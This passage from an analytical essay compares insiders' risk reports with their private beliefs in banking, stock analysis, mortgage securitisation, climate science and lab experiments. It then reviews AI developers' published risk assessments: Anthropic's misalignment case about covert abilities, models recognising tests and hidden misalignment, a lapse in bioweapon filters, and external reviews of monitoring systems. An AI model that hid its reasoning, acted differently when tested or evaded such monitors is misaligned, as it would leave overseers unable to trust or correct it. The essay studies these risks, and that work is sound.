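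This result is not very strong statistically. Its one-sided p-values are 0.036 to 0.046, and a two-sided test would double them. Grouping the errors another way lowers the one-sided p-values to between 0.021 and 0.025. In an earlier version, Malmendier and Shanthikumar explain that they test only for a negative relationship because a positive one would prove little. Even a strategic analyst likes some companies better than others, and may be more optimistic about those in both places.

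An analyst who expects a poor year followed by a good decade could also honestly combine a low forecast with a "buy". Malmendier and Shanthikumar checked for this possibility using forecasts of long-term growth, and affiliated analysts were less optimistic in those forecasts too.

The incentive that affects the forecasts is a harder problem. The paired forecasts in the main test all come from the last 80 days before the annual earnings release, when managers want a forecast they can beat. An analyst who sincerely rates a company highly but lowers the forecast to help its managers will produce the same pattern as one who inflates a recommendation they don't believe. Both are acting strategically, so the pattern is decent evidence that affiliated analysts misreport something. It doesn't establish Malmendier and Shanthikumar's conclusion that these analysts knew their recommendations were too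 favourable.

The method is weaker still for judging individual analysts. Malmendier and Shanthikumar score each pair as the recommendation's distance above the consensus, in grades, minus the forecast's distance above the consensus, as a percentage of the share price. They count a positive score as strategic distortion and find one in 56% of pairs, but about half would be positive if the scores were pure noise. The two scales also aren't comparable. If other analysts say "buy" and expect earnings of $1.00, an analyst who says "strong buy" and forecasts $1.10 for a $20 share is more optimistic on both counts, yet the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which counts as strategic.

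The scores persist. An analyst with a positive score for a company had a 62% chance of another positive score the next time, compared with 49% for an analyst without one. The persistence was almost the same for affiliated and unaffiliated analysts. Malmendier and Shanthikumar infer from this that many unaffiliated analysts have hidden incentives. But an analyst who sincerely thinks a share is cheap would also keep recommending it without forecasting unusual earnings.

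### Default estimates that set a bank's own capital

Banks' reports to their regulators can be compared more directly with their prices, because a bank both estimates a borrower's risk and sets a price for it.

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, a large bank can use its own estimates of each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year to calculate how much capital it needs. A lower estimate reduces the requirement. For a typical borrower, raising the estimate from 0.38% to 0.49% would raise the requirement from 5.19% to 5.85% of an unsecured loan.

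*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied the 45 German banks that adopted this approach, using loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012. Supervisors approved the banks' models one portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates determined how much capital it had to hold against some loans but not yet against others.

| | Estimate sets capital | Estimate doesn't yet set capital |
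|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, range across years | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Some firms had loans from different banks, and the bank's risk estimate determined its required capital for some of these loans but not others. The banks were estimating the same firm's risk, so that risk can't explain a difference between their estimates. For the same firm in the same year, the estimate was 22% to 29% lower when it determined the bank's required capital. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates instead of the estimates would have raised the capital these banks needed for the unsecured part of their loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

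The second trace is that banks charged higher interest rates on the loans they reported as safer, even among loans to the same firm in the same year. These loans also required less capital, which made them cheaper to fund and by itself would justify a lower rate. Behn and colleagues conclude that the banks were aware of the risk.

They had to infer the interest rates from repayment schedules and firms' total interest payments, which they could do for only 11,759 yearly observations of loans. They control for a loan's size, its collateral and whether the bank is the firm's main lender, but the rate can also depend on other things, such as how badly the firm needs the money.

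Behn and colleagues also consider how an honest bank could end up with low estimates. A bank whose model happens to rate a firm too favourably is more likely to lend to it, and only banks that lend report an estimate. This is a version of the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder at an auction tends to be the one who overestimated the prize. But a bank that wins a customer because it thinks the firm is safe should be charging a low interest rate, and the rates on these loans were high.

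Rigid rules are a better innocent explanation. Once supervisors have approved a model, a bank can't easily change it, and the supervisors may object if loan officers override it too often. A loan officer who hears that a firm is about to lose its main customer can raise the interest rate at once, but the model's estimate doesn't change. The price then implies more risk than the report does, without anyone intending to mislead.

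To test this, Behn and colleagues compared two versions of the rules. If rigidity were the problem, banks with more discretion should have reported more accurately. Under the version with more discretion, reported risk tended to be lower and losses higher, which counts against rigidity as the cause. But the evidence is thin, because banks with less discretion underestimated defaults by more in the last three years, and most differences between the versions weren't significant in the more careful comparisons.

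Estimates for existing borrowers didn't fall when a portfolio moved to the new system, so the banks don't seem to have edited them. The errors were in the estimates for new loans. Estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009 than estimates for loans made the year before it, and by about 1 point more in 2010. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have stopped feeding unfavourable impressions of borrowers into their models. They say their paper is not about outright fraud.

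They also found the greatest underestimation where it saved the most capital. Under the formula, required capital rises fastest with estimated risk among safe borrowers. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, the average estimated default rate was 0.06%, but 0.53% defaulted. Part of this gap comes from sorting loans by their estimates. If honest estimates contain random errors, the lowest ones will include many that are low by mistake, so the bottom group will look too optimistic. But random errors would also make the highest estimates too high, and even those were slightly too low. The comparison between banks avoids the sorting problem. In the same year, banks with less capital to spare gave the same firm lower estimates than other banks did.

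### American banks rating the same loans

In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) looked for the same pattern in syndicated loans, which several banks share. Their data cover 15 large banks and 14,870 loans from 2010 to 2013. For each loan, they compared each bank's estimated chance of default with the median estimate of the banks sharing it.

One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median and another's averaged 69% above it. Banks with less capital reported less risk. A capital ratio one percentage point lower went with estimates about 0.07 points lower, compared with a median estimate of 0.7%. Plosser and Santos don't test these estimates against actual defaults, so the low-capital banks could in principle have been the accurate ones.

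The relationship holds when Plosser and Santos follow the same bank over time, which rules out the explanation that some banks are always less worried about risk and so hold less capital and give lower estimates. It is stronger for private companies, where outsiders have less information to check an estimate against.

The distortion is also stronger for risky borrowers, which they present as further evidence of an incentive because a bank has to lower a high estimate by more to save the same capital. Behn and colleagues expected and found the opposite, reasoning that small changes to low estimates save the most. One paper measures the distortion in percentage points and the other mostly in proportions, so their results needn't conflict. But if both results count as support for the theory, it doesn't predict very much.

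Plosser and Santos also compared banks' reports with their loan prices. For eight banks that led enough syndicates, they estimated how closely the interest rate followed the bank's own default estimate and the terms of the loan. Low-capital banks charged more for each unit of risk they reported, which is almost inevitable if their estimates are low. The more useful finding is that these banks' estimates explained less of the variation in their prices, which suggests they may have set prices using information they left out of their reports. The published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), keeps this finding. However, eight banks are very few for a comparison between banks, and a bank with a crude model would produce the same weak relationship.

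Banks' risk estimates also differ a great deal for reasons unrelated to saving capital. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, compared nine large American banks and found that they disagreed widely about the risk of the same loans, but only a few gave consistently higher or lower estimates than the others.

The newest evidence casts more doubt on the incentive explanation. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues (2026) studied syndicated loans from late 2014 to mid-2025. The highest and lowest estimates for a loan typically differed by 0.51 percentage points, about 90% of the median estimate. To see where the gaps came from, they fitted a simple model to each bank's past estimates, using facts such as a borrower's profits and debts, and then predicted the bank's estimate for each new loan.

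Better-capitalised banks did not report systematically different risks from other banks, but their estimates departed more from the model's predictions. If banks short of capital were shading their estimates, those banks should have departed more. Jin and colleagues attribute most of the departures to information but don't rule out bias. They cite a 2025 study by Owens and Sokolowski, which found that banks tend to be more optimistic than outside rating agencies.

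Banks with more pessimistic estimates of a loan's risk were also more likely to give up their share of it and leave the syndicate over the following year. So the estimates predict what a bank does with its own money and aren't just numbers for the regulator. They could still be biased, because if a bank reported every risk as a fifth lower than it believed, its highest estimates would be for the same loans it most wanted to sell.

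The American studies may disagree because the incentives changed. In Plosser and Santos's data, some banks were still in a trial period under the new rules, so their estimates didn't yet determine their capital requirements but might help them win approval for a favourable model. By the period Jin and colleagues study, the estimates were part of the annual stress tests, and systematic errors could lead the Federal Reserve to restrict a bank's dividends. The German result remains the strongest of the three, because it compares estimates that determined capital requirements with estimates that didn't, and checks both against actual defaults.

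### Trading losses

Banks also report how much they might lose on their trading. The usual measure is value at risk, a loss the bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100, or two or three days a year. A bank that exceeds it much more often has underestimated its risk.

*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that when a bank's equity capital fell, its losses exceeded its reported value at risk more often in the next quarter. The effect was larger for banks with big trading operations and when the financial system was under stress.

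This design uses outcomes to measure the error and changes in capital to measure the incentive, without a second record of what the bank believed. Ordinary overconfidence should make a bank exceed its limits too often regardless of how much capital it has. However, volatile markets can reduce a bank's capital and also cause a model fitted to calmer months to underestimate the next quarter's losses, without any intent to under-report. Begley and colleagues therefore also use a regulatory threshold at which the gain from under-reporting changes abruptly. This test is more convincing because there is no reason to expect market shocks to line up with the regulator's thresholds.

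### Securitisation managers' own houses

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and sold them as safe. After house prices collapsed, many people assumed the bankers had known the market was a bubble. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested this assumption by looking at what such bankers did with their own homes.

They took 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of a 2006 securitisation conference and traced their property transactions through public records. The comparison groups were 400 stock analysts who didn't follow housebuilders and 400 lawyers who didn't specialise in property. If the managers knew that prices would crash, they should have sold houses near the peak, or at least avoided buying more.

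On average, the managers timed the housing market no better than the comparison groups, and during the boom they were more likely to buy a second home or move to a more expensive one. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the managers largely shared the belief that housing was sound.

A manager's purchase of a holiday home is good evidence of their private beliefs because they didn't need to buy one to mislead investors. A manager who privately expected a crash would have had to lose a lot of their own money just to appear optimistic, and few investors would have been watching.

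House purchases depend on more than beliefs about prices, though. Securitisation paid very well during the boom, and people with large bonuses buy larger houses. The comparison groups were also well paid, but their incomes may not have grown in the same way. Someone who expected prices to dip might still have bought a house to live in, so the purchases could hide mild pessimism. But wanting a home seems a poor explanation for why someone who expected a collapse would buy.

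The greater difficulty is that the managers' home purchases are evidence of what they believed about the housing market, whereas investors were buying particular mortgages. A manager could sincerely expect prices to keep rising while knowing that many borrowers in a pool had exaggerated their incomes. The manager might have thought this didn't matter, because those borrowers could refinance or sell while prices rose. The purchases are evidence against a conspiracy of people who foresaw the crash, but they can't show that the managers described each security honestly.

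The managers' home purchases also can't rule out motivated belief. Their careers depended on housing, which gave them a reason to persuade themselves that it was safe, and managers who had persuaded themselves would buy homes.

### Exxon's internal climate projections

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) collected the global warming projections that scientists at Exxon, and later ExxonMobil, recorded in internal documents and scientific articles between 1977 and 2003. They compared these projections with the temperatures that followed.

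Depending on the method of comparison, 63% to 83% of the projections were consistent with the later warming. The average projected warming was about 0.2°C per decade, and the projections were at least as accurate as those of independent academic and government scientists. The company's scientists also rejected the idea of a coming ice age and expected human-caused warming to become detectable around the year 2000. But in public, the company emphasised uncertainty and disparaged climate models.

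Exxon's internal projections were accurate and much the same as other forecasters', which largely rules out the most charitable explanation, that Exxon was less worried than outsiders because it had reassuring private information. But the sincerity of its public reassurances depends on what its executives believed, whether or not the projections were accurate. If the scientists had projected twice the true warming and the executives had believed them, those reassurances would have been just as insincere.

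The main question is whether the people who made the public statements believed the projections. There is some evidence that the science reached them. In 1977 an Exxon scientist, James Black, told the company's management committee that burning fossil fuels was the most likely way humans were changing the climate. But the executives who spoke for the company in the 1990s did not all attend that briefing, and managers can hear a briefing without accepting it. NASA's managers, for example, put the Shuttle's risk a thousand times lower than their engineers did.

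The public statements were also often about uncertainty rather than a number. Someone can accept 0.2°C of warming per decade as the best estimate and still sincerely think the evidence is too weak to justify expensive policies. The contradiction is clearest where the company denied its own scientists' conclusions, such as that climate models were useful for projecting warming.

Many of the projections appeared in scientific journals, so Exxon wasn't keeping all of its evidence secret. Publication makes the articles weaker evidence of private opinion, but it also makes their content harder to dismiss as careless talk. The internal documents have a different weakness because outsiders see only those that journalists, archives or courts have made public, and people looking for deception are more likely to publish a damning memo than a dull one.

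### Why the verdicts differ

Part of the difference probably reflects a real difference in what the insiders believed. Bankers who arranged mortgage securities may have thought the housing market was sound, while a bank that understated its borrowers' risk may have known the risk was higher. But the studies also differ in whose beliefs they measure.

The house purchases and the analysts' forecasts were made by the individuals whose sincerity is in question. In the bank studies and the Exxon study, the report and the price or internal paper it is compared with can come from different people. A loan officer sets the interest rate after meeting the borrower, while a risk department runs the model and someone else sends the result to the regulator. Each might honestly believe their own number, but the bank's report would still be too favourable, and would stay that way because nobody gained by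 putting the loan officer's doubts into the model.

Whether to call this strategic optimism depends on why the information didn't reach the report. If managers discouraged staff from passing on bad news because reporting it would raise capital requirements, the organisation misreported strategically, even though the person who signed the report was sincere. If the computer system had no field for the information, the misreporting wasn't strategic. We can't tell from interest rates which of these happened, and Feynman faced the same ambiguity at NASA.

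Insiders' prices, purchases and internal papers are a better check on their reports the more closely they concern the same risk. A loan's price and its estimated chance of default concern the same borrower in the same year, so a conflict between them is hard to explain away. A securitisation manager's house purchase is only loosely related to the mortgages in the securities they sold. A loose match makes it easier for a strategic insider to look sincere, because they can act on one belief while misreporting another. The finding that securitisation managers were sincere would therefore be more secure if they had put their savings into the securities they sold.

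A trace is also more trustworthy if faking it is expensive. German supervisors didn't see the interest rates on individual loans, so the banks had no reason to disguise them. Had the supervisors started checking, a bank could have hidden its real opinion of risky borrowers only by charging them too little and bearing the losses. An internal memo costs almost nothing to fake. Company lawyers who have seen Exxon's reputation suffer over old documents may also advise scientists to write less down, and later researchers may then find no conflict between what the company wrote and what it told the public.

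## Experiments in which the researcher knows the signal

In an experiment, the researcher creates the private signal and decides how noisy it is, so the efficient weight is known and doesn't have to be inferred from thousands of forecasts. The researcher can also choose at random who gains from a favourable report, and can ask people in private what they believe. Such experiments have found both sincere overweighting and deliberate exaggeration. They have also found that an incentive to persuade others can change what a person sincerely believes, which makes the division between strategic and biased optimism much less clear.

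### Measuring the weight directly

Fellner and Krügel (2012), in *Judgmental Overconfidence and Trading Activity*, asked each of 168 students in Jena to predict 60 numbers drawn from a normal distribution with an average of 585 and a standard deviation of 50. Before each prediction, the student saw a signal equal to the true number plus a random error, which also had a standard deviation of 50. The signal and the average were therefore equally informative, so the efficient weight on the signal was 0.5. A student who saw 685 should have predicted 635. Students learned the true number after every round, and one randomly chosen round determined their pay, which was €6 minus 1.5 cents for each unit of error.

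Fellner and Krügel told 88 of the students how the numbers were distributed, but not how noisy the signals were. These students gave the signal an average weight of 0.65, as if it were almost twice as precise as it really was. The other 80 knew only the range of possible numbers, and their average weight was 0.87. Some of that extra weight is reasonable, because a person who doesn't know which numbers are typical has little else to rely on.

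Fellner and Krügel regressed each student's predictions on the signals themselves. A student's careless slips have no effect on the signals, so they can't be mistaken for overweighting, as they can in Chen and Jiang's regression. Nobody else saw the predictions, so the students had no rivals to beat or clients to impress. This is good evidence that people overweight private signals even when they have no strategic reason to.

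The students also took two standard tests of overconfidence that ask for 90% ranges. On ten general-knowledge questions, their ranges missed an average of 5.8 answers, when well-calibrated ranges would have missed one. On ten forecasts of computer-generated time series, they missed only 1.2. Students who did badly on one test tended to do badly on the other (a correlation of 0.50), but both tests were poor predictors of the weight students gave to signals. Three of the four correlations with those weights ranged from −0.05 to 0.17 and were not significant. The fourth, between the time-series test and the weights of the better-informed students, was 0.31, and it nearly halved when Fellner and Krügel controlled for other influences.

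So a researcher can't use narrow ranges as a substitute for measuring the weight people give their private signals. This weakens one piece of evidence from the survey of economic forecasters, where Broer and Kohlhas found that the ranges for inflation were too narrow. The forecasters were probably overconfident in some sense, but they could still have given their private signals the right weight.

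### Confidence with and without an audience

Van Zant (2021), in *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, compared the confidence people express to a client with the confidence they express in private. In the first experiment, 216 online workers looked at a year of prices for each of ten shares, predicted whether the price would be above or below a given level a month later, and stated their confidence. Some did this privately. The others were advisers, and a partner with less information saw their stated confidence. Each time the partner chose to see the adviser's prediction, the adviser earned a ticket in a $50 raffle.

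Overall, the participants were 81% confident and right 53% of the time. Advisers were more overconfident than private judges by about a third of a standard deviation, or roughly three percentage points. The private judges, who had no audience, were still overconfident by about 26 points, so the audience accounted for only a small part of the overconfidence.

The advisers' exaggeration also did them no good. Their "partner" was really an algorithm based on earlier participants' choices. After the first round, each extra point of confidence in a wrong prediction cut the adviser's odds of being hired next time by 5%, while extra confidence in a right one didn't raise them. Advisers were still more overconfident than private judges in the tenth round, though the feedback was noisy and they might have learned eventually. So a researcher who changes the rewards and sees no change in people's reports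 can't conclude that the reports are sincere, because people may go on exaggerating out of habit.

The second experiment tested whether advisers believed their own claims. Van Zant had 362 workers state their confidence first as advisers and then in private, when they were paid for accuracy. For half of them, the form drew attention to their competence ("There is a ___% chance that I can accurately tell you..."). The other half gave the chance that the share price would be above or below the level. The competence wording raised advisers' stated confidence by 0.46 standard deviations. In their private answers, the difference fell to 0.14 and was no longer significant. Van Zant concludes that the advisers were inflating their confidence on purpose.

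This is convincing about the inflation that the wording caused, but it doesn't show that the advisers' private answers were free of self-deception. The margin of error on the 0.14 runs from −0.06 to 0.35, so the effect could be as large as those found in other experiments. Both groups had also just acted as advisers trying to win a client. If that role had made all of them sincerely more confident, comparing the two wordings would not have revealed it.

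### A retracted study of working analysts

One experiment seemed to settle the question for real stock analysts. In *Relationship Incentives and the Optimistic/Pessimistic Pattern in Analysts' Forecasts*, Libby, Hunton and colleagues (2008) reported that 81 experienced analysts from two brokerages made optimistic forecasts early in the quarter and pessimistic ones late in the quarter. They also claimed that the pattern was stronger when the analysts had a good relationship with the company's management, and that the analysts said afterwards they had done this knowingly.

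The journal retracted the paper in September 2015. According to the *Retraction Statement* (2015), James Hunton had gathered the data, and his university had found him guilty of scientific misconduct in two other articles. The three co-authors asked for the retraction because they could no longer confirm that the data were valid. Hunton maintained through a lawyer that the data were valid, but said no one could check them because the firm that supplied them no longer existed. Retraction Watch, which tracks withdrawn research, has counted 37 retractions of Hunton's papers.

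The study should therefore not be used as evidence, although older work on analysts' incentives may still rely on it. Its loss matters because it tested working analysts and asked them about their motives, while the other experiments here used students, online workers and competitive debaters.

### People who persuade themselves

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better, since a person who believes a claim gives fewer signs of lying. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested this with 288 participants in Munich. Everyone took an intelligence test in a group of four. Half the participants then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing interviewers, face to face, that they had scored in the top two of their group. Before the interviews, all participants privately estimated their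 chance of being in the top two, and a more accurate estimate gave them a better chance of winning €3.

Half of the people in such groups are in the top two, so accurate estimates should average about 50%. People who expected to persuade someone gave an average of 62.0%, compared with 57.8% for those who didn't know about the interviews. This difference is barely significant and depends on one unusual participant, but a second experiment with 400 people found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%.

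The extra confidence made the interviewees more persuasive. Schwardmann and van der Weele gave them feedback that was wrong a quarter of the time, which raised some people's confidence by chance. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the interviewers' estimates by about a third of a point, though the interviewees could say only one sentence. About half of the effect came from the number they stated and the rest from how they came across. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that people who expected to persuade others overestimated their performance more, and that they looked for information in a way that brought them more flattering feedback.

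Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied this question outside the laboratory, with 473 debaters at four international debating competitions. The organisers assign each debater a side at random, so those arguing for a motion should start with the same beliefs as those arguing against it. The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and then, just before the debate, estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true, such as a claim about the share of British survey respondents who disliked the Schengen Area. They also estimated how likely their side was to win in the other rooms, where their own skill made no difference.

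After a quarter of an hour, debaters arguing for the proposition gave facts that helped it a probability 7.2 percentage points higher than debaters arguing against it did. The gap in confidence about their side's chances in the other rooms was 5.9 points. Both gaps are about a quarter of a standard deviation. After an hour of hearing the other side's arguments, the gaps were about 5 points for the facts and 8 points for their side's chances. Experienced debaters were less biased about the facts, but not about their side's chances.

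Part of the cause was that debaters had spent their preparation time collecting arguments for one side and didn't allow for this when they judged the facts. An insider who spends years explaining to investors or regulators why a product is safe will also know more reassuring arguments than worrying ones.

### How much the accuracy payments prove

In these experiments, the researchers treat the private answers as sincere partly because people lost money by giving inaccurate ones, but the losses were tiny. In the Munich experiment, a person who believed 57.8% and reported 62.0% would have lost about a quarter of a cent in expected winnings. Fellner and Krügel's better-informed students lost about two cents by using a weight of 0.65 instead of 0.5.

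Schwardmann and colleagues raised the prize for an accurate answer from €5 to €50. The gap in factual beliefs didn't shrink, and the fall in the confidence gap wasn't significant. But their payment rule penalises the square of the distance between what a person reports and what they believe, so small misreports cost very little. If each side had deliberately moved its answers by 3.6 points, half of the observed gap, the expected cost would have been less than one cent with the small prize and under seven cents with the large one, and only if the organisers happened to draw that answer for payment. Debaters who wanted to stay loyal to their side on the survey form could therefore easily have afforded to misreport their beliefs, even with the larger prize.

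The better argument for sincerity is that the participants had nothing to gain by misreporting, because their opponents and interviewers never saw the answers. Schwardmann and van der Weele also looked for signs that people wanted to appear consistent in front of the experimenter, and found none. Some evidence comes from choices with more at stake. In an experiment by Chen and Gesche, reviewed by Schwardmann and colleagues, a commission for recommending one investment also made advisers 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves. The experiment had only 99 participants, but it supports the doubt about the securitisation managers' house purchases, since a sincere purchase can still result from how the buyer is paid.

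### Sincere beliefs that follow incentives

Suppose three managers at a rocket company see the same evidence, which supports a 4% chance that a launch will fail. The company may offer a bonus if the launch goes ahead. The table shows what each manager reports to the regulator and what each would say privately if paid only for accuracy.

| Manager | Report, no bonus | Report, bonus | Private answer, no bonus | Private answer, bonus |
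|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic optimist | 4% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Optimist regardless of pay | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Motivated believer | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

The strategic optimist and the motivated believer will respond in the same way if a researcher introduces the bonus and observes only their reports. A researcher who starts after the bonus is in place and compares reports with private answers will find that the motivated believer is sincere. The lottery test in *Identification of misreported beliefs* would give the same result, because this manager's report matches the belief. To tell all three apart, the researcher needs private answers both with and without the bonus.

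Forecasts can respond to incentives without anyone deliberately shading them. Analysts might have believed every forecast behind Chen and Jiang's results on trading commissions and on the time left before an earnings release, and behind the finding that analysts' bias depends on competition between brokerages. The evidence of deliberate shading from German banks is stronger, because a bank that had persuaded itself that a borrower was safe would have had no reason to charge that borrower more.

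The order of events offers another way to tell strategic from biased optimism. Schwardmann and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment by Babcock and colleagues, in which 94 people negotiated in pairs over a fictitious trial and earned money for predicting the judge's award. The two predictions in a pair were about $25,000 further apart when people learned which side they were on before reading the case rather than afterwards. A replication found effects about half as large. People can exaggerate deliberately whenever the incentive arrives, but motivated believers are most affected if the incentive is there while they are still interpreting the evidence. Most insiders are in that position, since they know who employs them before they see any test results.

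### Hiring people who read the evidence differently

An organisation can also acquire convenient beliefs through hiring. *Confidence and Organizations* models when it would want employees who misread their information, assuming that the employee and the organisation agree on how common each situation is but want somewhat different decisions. The organisation prefers an overconfident employee if an accurate one would respond too little to news, and an underconfident one if an accurate one would respond too much.

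In one of the paper's examples, the director of a nuclear plant hires a manager to decide how much to spend on safety. Suppose the director wants to spend 10 when the danger is high and 4 when it is low, while the manager wants to spend 10 and 2. High and low danger are equally likely, and the manager's private signal is right 75% of the time. An accurate manager will spend 8 after a worrying signal and 4 after a reassuring one, but the director would choose 8.5 and 5.5, so the manager's spending changes too much with the signal. The best candidate for the director to hire in this model believes the signal is right only about 69% of the time, and spends 7.5 and 4.5.

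This result suggests that organisations don't always gain from overconfident staff. The director in the model wants someone who is slow to trust good news, and accepts that this person will also react too little to bad news. But this director wants good decisions, and an organisation that wanted favourable reports for outsiders could have quite different preferences. The model also doesn't cover people who are simply optimistic about the underlying danger.

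If an organisation hires optimists, they would give the same answer in private or after a change in their pay. Tests on individual employees would therefore miss how the organisation's incentives affect its reports.

### What small stakes and short experiments leave open

The experiments show that each mechanism exists, but they don't show how common it is among professionals. The effect on the debaters was only about a fifth of the average in the laboratory studies reviewed by Schwardmann and colleagues, who suggest that journals may favour large effects and that laboratory researchers may choose topics on which people are easy to sway. Real insiders might be even less biased, because a serious error could end their careers.

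Insiders might be much more biased than debaters. A debater may argue the opposite side of the next motion, whereas an insider may defend the same project for a decade, among colleagues who also depend on it. An experiment that lasts an afternoon can't show whether self-persuasion builds up or wears off over those years.

In all of these experiments, the researchers could pay for accuracy because they either had the right answer already or would have it within days. With a rare disaster, even an enormous payment barely rewards honesty. Under the debaters' payment rule with a prize of €1 million, an engineer who believed a disaster had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, but reported 1 in 10,000, would expect to lose 81 cents.

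## What outsiders can see of AI developers' risk assessments

AI developers assess disasters that may never happen, so paying them for accuracy wouldn't do much to make them honest either. Most of the evidence is inside the companies, so outsiders have to rely on what the developers publish and on the accounts of a few reviewers given access.

The fullest record is for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company has published long risk reports since 2025 and has shown more complete, private versions to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

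### From claims to a rating

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out on August 14 and covers the company's models up to July 15. The 186-page report deals with three threats. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide on the forum LessWrong, lists them as misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

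The case on misalignment is the most formal of the three. It has eight main claims, each with a rating in words.

| Claim | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|
| Models have strong abilities to act covertly | Unlikely |
| Expected harm from misalignment the company knows about | Low |
| Severe misalignment that is unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely |
| Expected harm from severe, unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts | Low |
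| Safeguards would limit the harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| Safeguards would limit the harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| The company has thought of the threats that matter | Sufficient |
| Risk from misalignment that someone engineers on purpose | Low |

The claims act as a series of barriers, some weaker than others. Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only somewhat likely to hold if a model were thoroughly misaligned without the company knowing. The overall rating of that danger therefore depends heavily on the claim that such a model is very unlikely to exist.

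Anthropic supports that claim with four lines of evidence, each of which supports a weaker conclusion. Experience with earlier models and Anthropic's tests of the current ones each make hidden, pervasive misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour and a review of how Anthropic trained the current models each make it only "somewhat unlikely".

Whether four moderate reassurances add up to a strong one depends on how much they overlap. Suppose that two of the lines of evidence would each, alone, lower a 50% suspicion to 15% ("unlikely"), and the other two would each lower it to 30% ("somewhat unlikely"). If the four are independent, together they lower it to about 0.6%. If they all rest on the same assumption, for example that tests would reveal a misaligned model, it stays near 15%. Readers of the public report can judge the overlap because Anthropic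 sets out the arguments, but they can't see all the underlying data.

### Why "very low" became "low"

In its previous report, from February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low". In August it raised the rating to "low", but noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so the change is partly a judgement about how cautious to be.

Anthropic's first assessment suggests why the lower rating had become harder to defend. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk from the models of summer 2025 at "very low, but not fully negligible". They based this largely on what the models couldn't do. Claude Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, and it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on them. By August 2026, Anthropic claimed only that strong covert abilities were *unlikely*.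 As models become more capable, more of the argument has to rest on how they behave and how well the company watches them, which is harder to establish than an inability.

Anthropic lists four limitations of its case. The models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes, their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get bigger, they might recognise tests more often than it thinks, and some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but this review is hardly independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

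Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that it also became noticeably less confident in this rating, because its best tests had become too easy to distinguish one model from the next. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's products.

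The most awkward disclosure concerned the filters Anthropic runs to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these filters didn't run on a large body of conversations with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic didn't notice for 11 months, and it then revised its rating for known types of weapon for the worse. Its earlier assessment was too favourable because the people who wrote it were wrong about their own safeguards, not because they had shaded it.

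Anthropic presumably did itself some harm by admitting mistakes in its risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he hadn't expected the company to disclose all its mistakes, and that he found the report moderately reassuring on the assumption that it isn't "silently omitting the worst". Readers of the public version can't check that assumption.

Outsiders can at least see where some of the gaps in these assessments are. In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic said it removed text that would increase the risk of misuse if published, or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify it. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic blacked out a whole appendix, including the title.

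### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish

The other leading developers organise their disclosures mainly around product releases. OpenAI publishes a system card with each major model, giving test results and the company's judgement on whether the model has reached a danger level set out in its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind does much the same through model cards and separate reports under its Frontier Safety Framework. These documents contain a lot of evidence about individual models but are less useful for judging how much risk the company as a whole is running, including from models it uses internally and may never release. Anthropic's August report covers one such model, known as Model 2.

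METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a pilot external assessment of misalignment risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

OpenAI gave outsiders closer access that summer but let them publish less. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent a researcher to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. The researchers wrote a 61-page report for the company and agreed to publish only a broad summary, as The Straits Times reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers had no independent right to disclose any redactions, so readers can't tell whether anything was removed.

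### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's assessments repeatedly since October 2025, with different kinds of access. It accepts no payment for this work, but AI companies give it free use of their models.

| Review | What METR saw | What METR concluded | What METR couldn't publish |
|---|---|---|---|
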